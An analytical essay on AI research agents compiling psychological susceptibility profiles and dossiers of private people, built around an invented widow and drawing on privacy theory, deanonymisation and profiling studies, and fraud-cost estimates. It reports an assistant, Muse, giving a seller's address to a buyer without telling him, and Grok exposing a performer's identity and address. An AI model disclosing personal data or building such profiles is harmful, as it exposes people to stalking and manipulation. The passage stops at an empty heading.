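# When AI research agents should refuse to profile people's psychological vulnerabilities

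## What a susceptibility profile is

A susceptibility profile is a record that describes an identifiable person's psychological weakness, whether reported or inferred, and links it to a way of influencing that person. Fraudsters, salespeople and intelligence officers have long kept such records by hand, but the work was too slow to be worth doing on most people. A research agent (an AI model that plans and carries out many web searches and other steps by itself to answer a request) can now assemble a file on a stranger in minutes and add a judgement about that stranger's loneliness, debts, grief or weakness for flattery.

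Joan Tranter, an invented example, is fifty-four, runs the payroll at a regional building-supplies company and sings in a choir. Her husband died eight months ago. Three people ask a research agent about her in the same week. One is an investigator at a law firm who is looking into false invoices at her company and hopes she will talk. Another is a marketer who sells retirement plans, and the third is a recruiter with a finance job to fill at a competitor. Each gives her name and employer, asks for some background, and then asks what she would respond to.

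Some answers to that line are harmless. Joan reads email, ignores unknown callers, and would probably like a shorter commute. A more harmful answer is that she has been alone since the funeral, that she misses being needed, and that a patient, friendly caller could get her to agree to things she would normally turn down. Nobody explicitly asked for that answer, but all three could use it.

### How the agent gets there

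*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple agent that can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. It repeats the first two actions until it has a pool of evidence, then writes a structured report from it. Bigger systems divide the work. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), a controlling component breaks the request into smaller questions, and other components read pages and condense them into a mini-report on each question. After every round, the controller either issues new tasks or hands over to a writer. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2025, the AI developer Anthropic's research feature works similarly, with one agent that plans and then creates others to search in parallel.

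For Joan, the plan might list her job, her professional standing, her interests and how to reach her, none of which concerns a weakness. The agent searches her name together with her employer's and reads the company's staff page and her choir's site. The choir's site mentions her husband, so the agent searches for him and finds an obituary. It checks that the town and the family names match, links the obituary to Joan, and continues searching.

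Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent with this kind of loop to measure the risk to privacy. After each round, the agent identified gaps in the file, suggested where to look next, and drew conclusions that no single source contained. It then used those conclusions in the next round. Running on GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, it found about 70 facts per person in a little over five minutes, and roughly 92% were correct. Human experts found about 15 in eighteen minutes but made no mistakes. The 30 subjects were consenting computer scientists with unusually full public records, so the agent would probably find less about Joan.

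The harm is therefore hard to see in the opening request, which gives the agent a name, an employer and an ordinary business question. By the time the agent writes its report, the troubling judgement may be one of twenty fields, alongside routine ones such as professional memberships and preferred contact method.

### Three conditions

The definition has three parts: an identifiable person, a stated or inferred weakness, and a link between that weakness and a means of influence. All three must be present, but they don't have to be in the same sentence. A report with "recently widowed, few close friends" under background and "a warm, unhurried personal approach will work best" under outreach meets the definition if the second remark is based on the first.

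The closest older term is the persuasion profile, which *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) defines as a set of estimates of one user's susceptibility to different persuasive strategies. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues explain in *Personalizing persuasive technologies* that a system can build such a profile from questionnaires or infer it from behaviour. For example, it might record that one shopper buys toothpaste because the advertisement calls it a best seller, and another because stocks are running low. But it would be a stretch to call a mild liking for best sellers a psychological weakness, so most persuasion profiles are not susceptibility profiles. The exceptions are those whose estimates rest on something like grief or fear.

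A profile that doesn't identify a person is an audience segment. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) mentions one that data brokers sell as "Rural everlasting", made up of older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the country. A marketer may use the label to exploit them, and that may well be wrong, but the label doesn't describe a particular person until somebody attaches names. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) reports that "sucker lists" are already sold openly. These come close to being susceptibility profiles in bulk, since they list people whom analysts have classed as vulnerable and buyers want them for that reason.

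Calo, a law professor, also supplies an objection to this condition. A firm can exploit a customer without knowing who she is. It only has to know that the person on the site today is the one who hesitated yesterday. This is a good point about advertising, and a reason to read "identifiable" broadly, to cover anyone a system can single out and reach again. It matters less for research agents, because their users usually start with a name.

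Without the weakness, the record is an ordinary dossier covering Joan's career, her choir and her preference for email. Dossiers also do harm, especially when they expose someone to harassment, but this one doesn't show how to manipulate her.

Without the link to influence, the profile becomes something like a clinical or welfare note. A bereavement counsellor may write that Joan is isolated and sleeping badly, and would be failing her by leaving it out. This boundary is the least clear of the three, because a good care plan does include what will move the patient. A note that Joan keeps appointments when a nurse rings the day before ties a weakness to a means of influence, and nobody should object to it. It differs from the marketer's version in who holds it and on what terms, which can't be seen from the wording. Some developers' rules avoid this difficulty by applying whether or not a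 profile includes a way to exploit the person. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, for example, bars compiling profiles of people based on their "personal circumstances".

### Weakness, preference and need

Most of what an agent could write about Joan's character describes her personality, preferences or needs rather than her vulnerabilities. Her conscientiousness is part of her personality, a lasting pattern in how she behaves. Choosing email over the telephone is a preference, and company in the evenings is a need, something she is worse off without. The need becomes a vulnerability when someone else can use it against her and she cannot easily prevent it.

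*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Joel Anderson's view that people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent events that would undermine what matters to them. Susceptibility is vulnerability to influence, so Joan is susceptible to a flatterer but only vulnerable to a burst pipe. Calo instead treats consumers as vulnerable when they cannot act in their own interest. The two definitions give different results for someone with no savings who takes an expensive loan. The loan may be the best choice open to her, so she is arguably not vulnerable under Calo's definition, but she is under Anderson's. In a susceptibility profile, her debt counts as a circumstance, and the psychological weakness is the panic or shame that makes her sign without reading.

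Calo makes a similar distinction in advertising. Most online tracking in 2014 matched products to people who might want them. Newer techniques started with a product and looked for the pitch that a particular person would find hardest to resist. A recruiter is doing the first if they learn that Joan wants a shorter commute, and the second if they learn that she cannot bear to disappoint people and plan the call around it.

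### Traits, states and who counts as vulnerable

Some weaknesses, such as credulity or impulsiveness, may last a lifetime. Others follow an event such as a death, a redundancy or a diagnosis, and fade. Helberger and colleagues borrow terms for this from earlier philosophical work. Inherent vulnerabilities, such as our dependence on other people, come with being human. Situational ones arise from circumstances and can be brief, intermittent or long. A humiliation at work may leave someone open to bad influence for a few days, and an illness may do so for months or years. Calo describes even shorter windows of vulnerability, such as the end of a tiring day of decisions. That example relies on research that treats willpower as a supply that runs down, which psychologists have since disputed. Another of his examples, which doesn't depend on that research, is a bereaved man who records a parent's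 death on a social network and later sees advertisements with a tearful father-and-son theme.

Unlike traits, passing states go out of date. Joan's grief will ease, but anyone who opens her file in three years will still find her described as "recently widowed and lonely" and may act on it.

Helberger and colleagues also distinguish vulnerabilities that have already shown themselves from latent ones. They argue that a company that holds persuasion profiles of its customers makes those customers latently vulnerable to manipulation, even if it never uses the profiles. If they are right, a research agent that profiles Joan does part of the damage by writing the profile, even though it usually never learns what happens to the document afterward. The agent could fairly call itself too remote from the harm if the harm began only when somebody exploited her.

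European consumer law has traditionally taken a narrow view of who is vulnerable. It judges most sales practices by their effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and observant, and makes an exception for identifiable groups who are vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity. Joan belongs to none of these groups. The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues instead that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can fall ill or come to harm. Helberger and colleagues apply this view to online markets, where they find everyone potentially vulnerable because sellers hold the data, control the relationship and design the setting in which people choose. Calo adds that firms can learn how to create moments of weakness as well as wait for them. The OECD concluded in *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) that most consumers, perhaps all, may increasingly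 experience vulnerability.

Critics of Fineman, as Helberger and colleagues report, object that a concept of vulnerability covering everybody hides the people who need help most. Helberger and colleagues answer that universal potential does not mean equal risk, and that a naive user is still easier to mislead than an expert. Vladeck, replying to Calo in 2014, accepted his account of what digital marketing can do but thought that some factors might soften the risks and that regulators had more power than Calo allowed. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes keeping the average-consumer standard without fundamental revision and addressing situational vulnerability in the explanatory recitals of a new law.

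Whatever group Joan belongs to, an agent can check whether its draft includes a weakness of hers and a way to use it. Neither view works well as a rule for the agent, because protecting only listed groups would allow the file on Joan, and treating every reader as vulnerable would rule out every well-targeted email.

### Private individuals and public figures

A private individual has no public role that would justify scrutiny of the matter in question. A public figure has such a role, through office or through prominence they have sought. Both definitions depend on the matter in question because hardly anyone is public in every respect. In Nissenbaum's example, citizens assume that officials do not know how individual citizens voted, but they expect to see how their representatives voted.

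Suppose Joan is also the unpaid treasurer of a flood-relief fund that has raised a large sum from the town. Donors and the local paper now have good reason to look at the accounts and her record with money. If some of the money has gone missing, they may have reason to ask about her debts as well. Her bereavement is still none of their business. Even the questions they may fairly ask are about what she did, not how to manipulate her. Likewise, a senator's votes, donors and investments are open to scrutiny, but a note on which kind of flattery the senator falls for helps only someone who plans to use it.

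### Contextual integrity

The counsellor's note and the treasurer's accounts both show that a fact can be appropriate for one person to have and inappropriate for another. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this by defining privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy or control. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, such as medicine, work or friendship. A full description of a flow has five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes.

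Joan tells her doctor that she has not slept properly since the funeral. She is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor writes to a sleep clinic, the doctor becomes the sender and the clinic the recipient. If a marketer buys the same fact, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the marketer becomes the recipient and the transmission principle changes from confidentiality to sale. The *Privacy* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* uses a similar pair of cases and suggests that most people would accept the first and resent the second.

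The obituary is a harder case because anyone may read it, but Nissenbaum denies that public access settles the matter. Ten shoppers who each glance at your trolley on different days are not equivalent to one company that records it every time. Joan's family published the notice so that friends could come to the funeral and write to her. An agent that copies it into a sales file changes who receives the information and the terms on which it was shared.

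Inference makes matters worse. Nissenbaum argues that deduced facts need their own norms, but says companies commonly assume they may use whatever they deduce as they like if they hold the raw facts legitimately. If the agent concludes from the obituary, the choir's site and some late-night posts that Joan is lonely, the norms for telling a stranger that someone is lonely apply, even if each source is public.

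There is some evidence that ordinary people think this way. Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants to rate how invasive various discoveries by a stranger would feel, and they rated conclusions pieced together from several sources as more invasive than inferences from a single text. Participants seemed less sure about the search itself, and their answers on whether looking into public information is an invasion at all ranged from not at all to severe.

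Nissenbaum wants to leave room for new and useful flows of information, so when a flow breaches existing norms, she weighs the interests of those affected, wider values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who expect leaks lie to their doctors, which makes medical care worse. Similarly, widows who learn that condolence pages are used to build sales lists may stop writing on them. The theory still starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, and Nissenbaum admits that critics may call this naive, because these norms can simply be the ones that suit the powerful.

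The five parameters also leave out what the recipient means to do with the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has argued for adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. Susceptibility profiles are a strong reason to add it. A recruiter who knows about Joan's husband might avoid calling on the anniversary of his death, or might call that day because she will be easier to rush. The subject, sender, recipient, information and terms of transfer could be the same in both cases.

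## Assembling public facts about one person, and the harm of doxxing

Nearly everything an agent would put in a file on Joan is already public. Ten years ago, a stranger could have gathered it by hand in an afternoon, but few strangers would have spent that long on a payroll manager. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. Public facts about most people are scattered, and finding and connecting them takes more effort than a stranger will usually make.

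The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in 1989, when journalists asked the FBI for its summary of a man's criminal record. Anyone willing to visit the right courthouses can see much of such a record. The Court still held that the man had a privacy interest in the compiled version, because few people would ever make the visits. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a European case with similar reasoning. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public.

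Combining facts can also create a harm that no single fact would cause, which privacy lawyers call the mosaic effect. Suppose the choir's calendar shows rehearsals every Thursday evening, the obituary shows that Joan is a widow, and a neighbour's photograph of a street party shows her front door with its number. Together, these facts suggest that her house is probably empty on Thursday evenings and help someone find it. US courts have applied the same reasoning to the police, treating long-term tracking of someone's movements as a search under the Constitution even though any passer-by could have seen each trip.

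Chen and colleagues sort exposed information into three tiers by how hard it is to find. The first tier is what a keyword search returns, such as Joan's work email. The second is facts that a single text implies but doesn't state. If Joan complains online about a junction on her commute and mentions a series she watched after school, a language model can estimate where she lives and how old she is. The third tier is the mosaic, which requires an agent that can search in several steps and combine what it finds.

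They also name six features of public information that make this possible, including persistence (pages stay up for years) and linkability (a name or photograph on one page leads to the next). Joan controls little of this information. Universities, employers and community groups publish most of the useful pages, usually to promote something or keep a record. They seldom want to take them down, and the choir has no reason to think its calendar is sensitive.

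Practical obscurity was arguably an accident, and an unfair one, because governments, newspapers and rich people could always pay for an investigation. A cheap agent benefits a tenant who wants to look into a landlord, or a small charity that wants to check its treasurer. But the landlord can use the same agent on every applicant for the flat, and most of them have done nothing that needs investigating.

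### An agent against private investigators

Paleka and colleagues measured how much of this protection is left. Their agent, which they have not released, needs a name and enough detail to rule out other people with the same name. It uses only sources that anyone can query online, but these include more than most people would call public. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, lists commercial databases among the sources, including services that search past data leaks. People did not choose to publish leaked data, so an agent that uses it can't be defended on the grounds that it only collects what they chose to publish.

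According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report, the subjects were volunteers who gave informed consent, and the study went through ethics review. The researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours they answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent did equally well for $16. With an average budget of $70 it reached 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had managed to answer.

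Seven people is a small sample, and the rules favoured the agent because they barred investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places and consulting offline records, as they normally would. Those limits may matter less to somebody who wants a file on Joan without her knowledge, since they may not want anyone ringing her neighbours. Even if the agent's true cost were three times as high, it would still be about a sixth of the price of a human investigator.

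Volunteers in the study also judged the dossiers about themselves. The agent wrote about 140 of these, which averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. They estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something comparable, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate. Twelve percent doubted that a specialist could do it at all. Most people have little idea how long an investigation takes, so the head-to-head test is better evidence on price.

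The agent occasionally found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. The two press reports describe one figure differently. 爱范儿 reports that 80% of volunteers found at least one item that shocked them, while Antipov reports that 80% found at least one that they considered extremely hard to find. About 27% thought that the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. A volunteer can consent to an investigation of her own life, but she cannot consent for her former partner or her brother.

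### Errors in a mostly accurate file

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. This is compatible with the high accuracy rating, because a long dossier will nearly always contain an error. When the researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, they found that about 3% of the statements were false and could not determine whether another 2% were true. If a dossier made 100 independent statements, each with a 3% chance of being false, it would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of containing no errors.

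Some of the agent's mistakes were funny, such as when it mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could ruin a career. Of the false statements assessed in the study, 13% could have caused major harm.

High accuracy makes these errors more dangerous in one respect. A recruiter who checks five facts about Joan and finds them all correct is likely to believe a false claim that she left an earlier job under suspicion. He never contacts her, so she has no chance to correct a file she doesn't know exists.

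At the end of the questionnaire, 42% of participants thought that AI assistants should usually refuse profiling tasks, 14% thought that they should usually help, and 44% took neither position. The sample could lean either way. People who let researchers investigate them are probably less protective of their privacy than most, but these participants had also just read a very long file about themselves. The question was about profiling tasks in general, so the answers don't show what participants would think of a specific case, such as a reporter looking into missing charity money. The researchers want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a form of misuse and to test models for it before release, as they already do for hacking.

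### Trying to stay hidden

Joan could try to make herself harder to profile by deleting old posts, but Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI-driven services kept showing people's profiles, including phone numbers, after they had deleted the original posts. Half of the ten large social media platforms whose policies they reviewed explicitly used language models to draw conclusions from people's published posts.

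Another option is to plant false information. Paleka and colleagues tested this with one volunteer, who posted small, reversible falsehoods online, such as a changed birth year and thanks to a girlfriend who didn't exist. The agent cross-checked its sources and noted in the dossier that the subject seemed to be obscuring his details on purpose. The only decoy that had any effect was the invented girlfriend, which raised the cost of the investigation by only 5%. One volunteer is weak evidence, but the result makes sense, since an agent can check a single false date against every true one already online.

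Chen and colleagues considered defences for AI companies, individuals and publishers. For companies, they evaluated protective instructions and controls on the material a model receives. For individuals, they tested hidden text meant to confuse an agent reading the page. They also proposed that publishers remove metadata and make pages harder to link to one another. The measures for individuals and publishers can only help if somebody applies them page by page, which Joan's choir is unlikely to do. A company can apply its measures once for everyone its model might be asked about, but they cover only that model.

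### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

So far Joan has posted under her own name. Suppose she also writes on a bereavement forum under a pseudonym, because she doesn't want colleagues to know how badly she is coping. Those posts would be the most useful material in the file to someone who wanted to exploit her. She is protected because nobody can easily connect them to her.

Researchers have known for decades that a few details can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. But attacks on pseudonymous accounts remained rare because they required either structured data, such as lists of film ratings, or hours of work by a skilled investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs neither. It uses language models to extract identifying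 clues from ordinary posts, search a large set of candidates for similar people, and reason about whether the best candidates match.

The researchers tested their system on three sets of accounts for which they knew the right answers. One set linked users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches (its recall), and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct (its precision). The best method without a language model had a recall close to zero. For 1,000 accounts that each have a match, the system's results would mean about 680 correct identifications and about 76 wrong ones, each of which could get someone blamed for what another person wrote.

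These figures probably overstate the danger to people who are careful about privacy. The Hacker News users had mentioned their other profiles, which is how the researchers knew the correct matches, and CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* notes that the people identified weren't trying hard to protect their privacy. In a separate test on participants in interviews run by Anthropic, the agent correctly identified only 9 of 125. The success rate also depends on the number of candidates. The Decoder reports the researchers' estimate that the attack would still succeed in roughly 35% to 45% of cases among a million candidates, but this is an extrapolation.

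Joan is not careful in this sense. She mentions the choir, the month-end payroll deadline and the week of the funeral because other people on the forum ask how she is. Paleka told CyberScoop that anyone whose safety depends on nobody spending hours trying to identify them should now consider that protection broken. A success rate of 9 in 125 seems too low to support his claim for everyone, but it is high enough to matter to an attacker who doesn't mind which people he identifies.

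### When investigating someone pays

Suppose a fraudster gains $2,000 from each person who falls for a personal approach, and his only expense is investigating people. If each investigation costs $284, he makes a profit only when more than 14.2% of the people he investigates fall for it, or about one in seven. If the cost drops to $16, he needs only more than 0.8%, or one in 125.

If he investigates 10,000 people and 2% fall for the approach, he takes $400,000 from 200 victims. He would lose $2.44 million if he used human investigators, who would cost $2.84 million, but he makes $240,000 with the agent because it costs only $160,000.

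This overstates the fraudster's gain in one way, because he could have sent everyone the same message without researching anyone, so only the extra gain from the file counts. If the plain message works on 1% of people and the researched one on 2%, the file adds $20 per person, which is $4 more than the agent costs. At $284, a file would have to raise his success rate by more than 14 percentage points, which is a large increase for any message. Whether knowing someone's weaknesses raises it by even one point is an empirical question.

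A fraudster also has to pay for the conversations that follow. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, estimated the cost of running romance scams with AI agents in a simulated online environment. Mid-sized open models cut costs by more than 90% compared with human labour. The leading commercial models' safety features remained effective, and very small models weren't capable enough. If using an agent cut the cost of a conversation from $200 to $20 (both invented figures), the break-even success rate for the whole operation would fall from 24.2% to 1.8%.

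At the old price, a fraudster would investigate only people he expected to get a lot of money from, such as company directors or rich widowers. The new price makes Joan worth investigating too. He could screen people with the shorter files that Chen and colleagues' agent produces for under $3, then spend $16 only on those who deserve a closer look.

Of the three people asking about Joan, the marketer gains the most from cheaper files. A law firm pursuing false invoices would readily pay $284 for background on a witness, and so would a recruiter filling a senior finance job. But the marketer may have a list of ten thousand names, and could never have paid to have them all investigated.

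The arithmetic applies less to people who aren't looking for profit. A man obsessed with a former partner may happily spend thirty hours searching, so practical obscurity never protected her very well from him, but an agent gives him skill. Obscurity protects better against the idly curious, who rarely spend an afternoon searching but may well click once. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a woman who shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, after which Meta AI began prompting her to look into information about her own family.

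### Doxxing and its victims

Doxxing is publishing or passing on someone's identifying or private information without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. The philosopher David Douglas's *Doxing: A Conceptual Analysis* (2016) distinguishes three types. Deanonymising doxxing reveals who is behind a pseudonym, as when someone posts Joan's real name on the bereavement forum. Targeting doxxing reveals normally obscure details that let people reach her, typically her home address. Delegitimising doxxing reveals something intimate that damages her credibility, such as a claim that the woman who runs the payroll is drinking heavily.

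One type of doxxing often leads to another. CyberScoop reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, revealed both the legal name and the address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name for more than a decade. The performer said other AI tools then spread the information online.

Douglas thinks that doxxing can be justified when it exposes wrongdoing and the public has an interest in knowing, but only if it reveals no more than is needed to show the wrong. If Joan had taken money from the flood-relief fund, a reporter could publish the transfers and her name, but not her address, which would add nothing to the proof. His definition of doxxing covers only release to the public, while a research agent usually gives its report to one person. For some victims that makes little difference, because a single person who has their address can turn up at their door.

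There are fewer studies of doxxing victims than one would expect. In *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*, Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues (2017) searched about 1.7 million text files from sites where people post doxxes and identified more than 5,000 doxxes. Most of those they examined by hand included an address. When posters gave a reason, it was often revenge or some idea of justice. Victims were more likely than other users to close their social media accounts or make them private afterwards. This loss is measurable, but it doesn't include what happened to victims offline.

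*Doxing Victimization and Emotional Problems* (2018), a survey of Hong Kong secondary-school students by Qiqi Chen, Ko Ling Chan and Anne Cheung, found more depression, anxiety and stress among those who had been doxxed. The survey measured students only once, so some of the difference may come from bullying that was already going on, but the doxxing probably caused some of it.

### Harms that need only an address

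In June 2025 a gunman went to the homes of Minnesota legislators at night. He killed one legislator and her husband, and wounded another and his wife. He needed to know where they lived, but he did not need to know their psychological vulnerabilities. Investigators reportedly found notebooks listing dozens of officials, many with home addresses, and a list of people-search sites, which sell addresses and other personal details. Politicians' addresses often appear in candidate filings too, so it is hard to know how much difference the sites made.

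The same is true of much of the harm associated with doxxing. Somebody with an address can stalk or burgle the person who lives there, or make a false emergency call that sends armed police to the house. An agent doing a harmless task can also expose someone to these risks. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a man who let Meta's assistant Muse sell a keyboard for him. Muse agreed to a sale and gave out his address without telling him, and the buyer arrived outside his house late at night. The two men made amends, but Muse could have given the address to someone dangerous.

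A search for someone's personal information can sometimes start from a photograph instead of a name. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, reports that the facial-recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that uses a face match to find possible addresses, employers and social media accounts. Anyone with such a tool and a photograph of a stranger at a protest could find where that stranger lives.

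Other harms depend on one particular fact about the person. An employer who sacks someone over a pseudonymous account only needs to know whose account it is. A blackmailer needs a secret and a way to get in touch. Neither has to understand the victim's character, although a blackmailer will do better if he can judge who would pay and who would go to the police.

Manipulation requires the most knowledge about a person, but often doesn't require an address. Consider a caller who introduces himself to Joan as an old colleague of her late husband and, after several friendly conversations, mentions an investment. He can get the husband's name and perhaps his former employer from the obituary, and he needs only Joan's phone number to reach her. An agent that withheld her address would protect her from a burglar but not from this caller. He also has to judge that Joan would welcome the call, that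 she would feel rude hanging up, and that she has nobody at home to consult. None of this appears on any page about her, so he or his agent would have to infer it.

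## Inferring psychological weaknesses from online traces

For more than a decade, researchers have measured how well computers can infer people's characteristics from their online traces. The inferences are good for age, sex and occupation but much weaker for loneliness and emotional fragility, which researchers have studied less.

### Personality from Likes

The early method needed a large group of people whose traits the researchers already knew. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, many of whom had also taken psychological tests. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 56,000 Likes, then condensed the columns into 100 components, or patterns of Likes that tend to occur together.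 They fitted an equation to predict a trait from those components and tested it on volunteers they had left out of the fitting.

The equation can predict a trait from Likes even when no one knows why they are related. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though there is no obvious connection. Few gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the predictions relied on popular and only mildly informative Likes, such as those for Britney Spears.

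For yes-or-no traits, the researchers measured how often the model could tell two people apart when one had the trait and the other didn't. It succeeded 88% of the time for gay and straight men, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 65% to 73% for users and non-users of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes. For traits on a scale, the researchers measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. They suggested that the last figure was low because satisfaction scores shift with mood, while Likes build up over years. If so, Likes are a poor guide to a passing state such as grief.

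*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reported results from 86,220 volunteers. Predictions from their Facebook Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with their own questionnaires, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. The 0.56 correlation is high for this field. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations from 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits. The correlation was 0.33 for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, which is the closest of the five to a weakness.

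A correlation of 0.33 is a poor basis for a claim about a named person. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people whom the model places in the more neurotic half belong there, compared with 50% if people were assigned at random. An advertiser with a million customers can still make money from that difference.

### Language models that need no special training

In 2013, a stranger who wanted to profile Joan would first have needed thousands of other people's test results. Today he can paste her posts into a language model and ask for a profile, because the model has already learned from enormous amounts of text how people of different ages, places and temperaments tend to write. He can also paste in her calendar, or give her photographs and screenshots to a model that accepts images.

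*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models could infer eight personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles. The attributes included age, sex, income, location and relationship status, but none was psychological. The best model was right 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of what human labellers would cost. Removing names and places with commercial anonymising tools didn't prevent these inferences, because dialect and context remained. However, the researchers wrote the "correct" answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the test shows that models can match careful human readers, who may also be wrong.

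In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked them to rate each user from 1 to 5 on the Big Five personality traits. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire scores, about the same as for models trained specifically to predict personality, and 20 posts were enough to achieve much of that accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both rated users as more neurotic and less conscientious than the users rated themselves.

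Asking the model again is a poor check on its answer. A recruiter who asks three times whether a candidate is anxious and gets the same answer each time has learned mostly that the model is consistent. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer the personality of each of 1,214 Italian Facebook users ten times. Gemini's answers barely changed between attempts, and the two models largely agreed with each other about extraversion and openness. But after the researchers averaged all the answers over two years of posts, the correlation with what users reported about themselves was only 0.31 for openness and 0.18 for neuroticism. Some of the shortfall arose because the questionnaire had just two questions per trait.

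### Whole profiles from posts and phones

These studies covered a fixed list of traits. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system that instead records whatever personal information it finds in a pseudonymous user's posts. It processes the posts in batches of ten. One of its four agents extracts personal details, each with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5, and another removes duplicates and resolves contradictions.

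It found an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. More than half were sensitive, such as those about relationships, health, money and what the researchers classed as secrets. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5. About 98% of attributes had such a score. But the researchers didn't know who the users were, so they could only check whether each attribute followed from the posts, not whether the posts were true.

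Du and colleagues profiled 220 Twitter users, who were public figures, academics and doctoral students, and had better answers to check the profiles against. After they masked names, places and organisations in the tweets, between 82% and 91% of the inferred attributes were correct, depending on the model and the group. A profile cost about 59 cents with GPT-4 and took half a minute. They checked the academics' and students' profiles against homepages and professional profiles. For public figures, they used a separate copy of GPT-4 to check whether each profile matched the model's existing information about the person. Both methods work well for checking a job or a degree, but people rarely mention on their homepages that they are lonely.

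Reddit users who revealed sensitive things tended to reveal less about who they were, which is mildly reassuring for Joan, who posts under a pseudonym on the bereavement forum. But for the ten users who revealed the most about their identity, Du and colleagues could narrow the candidates on LinkedIn to fewer than five each, and location, occupation, education and gender were enough to single out one user.

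The people being profiled are better placed to judge such inferences. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 American phone users to try it. The app collected their contacts, current location, calendar entries and ten photographs, preferring pictures from folders with names such as "private". Two open models drafted inferences about matters such as health, politics and relationships. The app then showed each user the five inferences that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.

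Users rated 49% of the inferences accurate, 17% somewhat accurate and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues note that data brokers did worse in an earlier study, with 24% accuracy on gender and age bracket, but Priva-See, unlike the brokers, could choose which five claims to make. The researchers also expect companies with more data and computing power to do better than their prototype.

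About a third of the errors were wrong guesses about income, some because the system assumed that anyone living in a wealthy area was wealthy. Nearly a fifth had the timing wrong, for example by describing something in the user's past as current. About 12% were true of somebody else, such as a relative in a photograph. An agent could easily make all three mistakes about Joan. It could take her late husband's debts for hers, or find a three-year-old post about a bad winter and describe her as depressed now.

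Of some 2,300 inferences, only about 60 (2.6%) concerned mental health and 2 (0.1%) gambling, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how accurately weaknesses can be inferred. Many of Radway and colleagues' published mental-health examples hardly needed inference, because the calendar listed counselling appointments. A research agent on the open web can't see Joan's calendar, but an assistant with access to her sister's phone might. Roughly a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them".

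### Distress, loneliness and money

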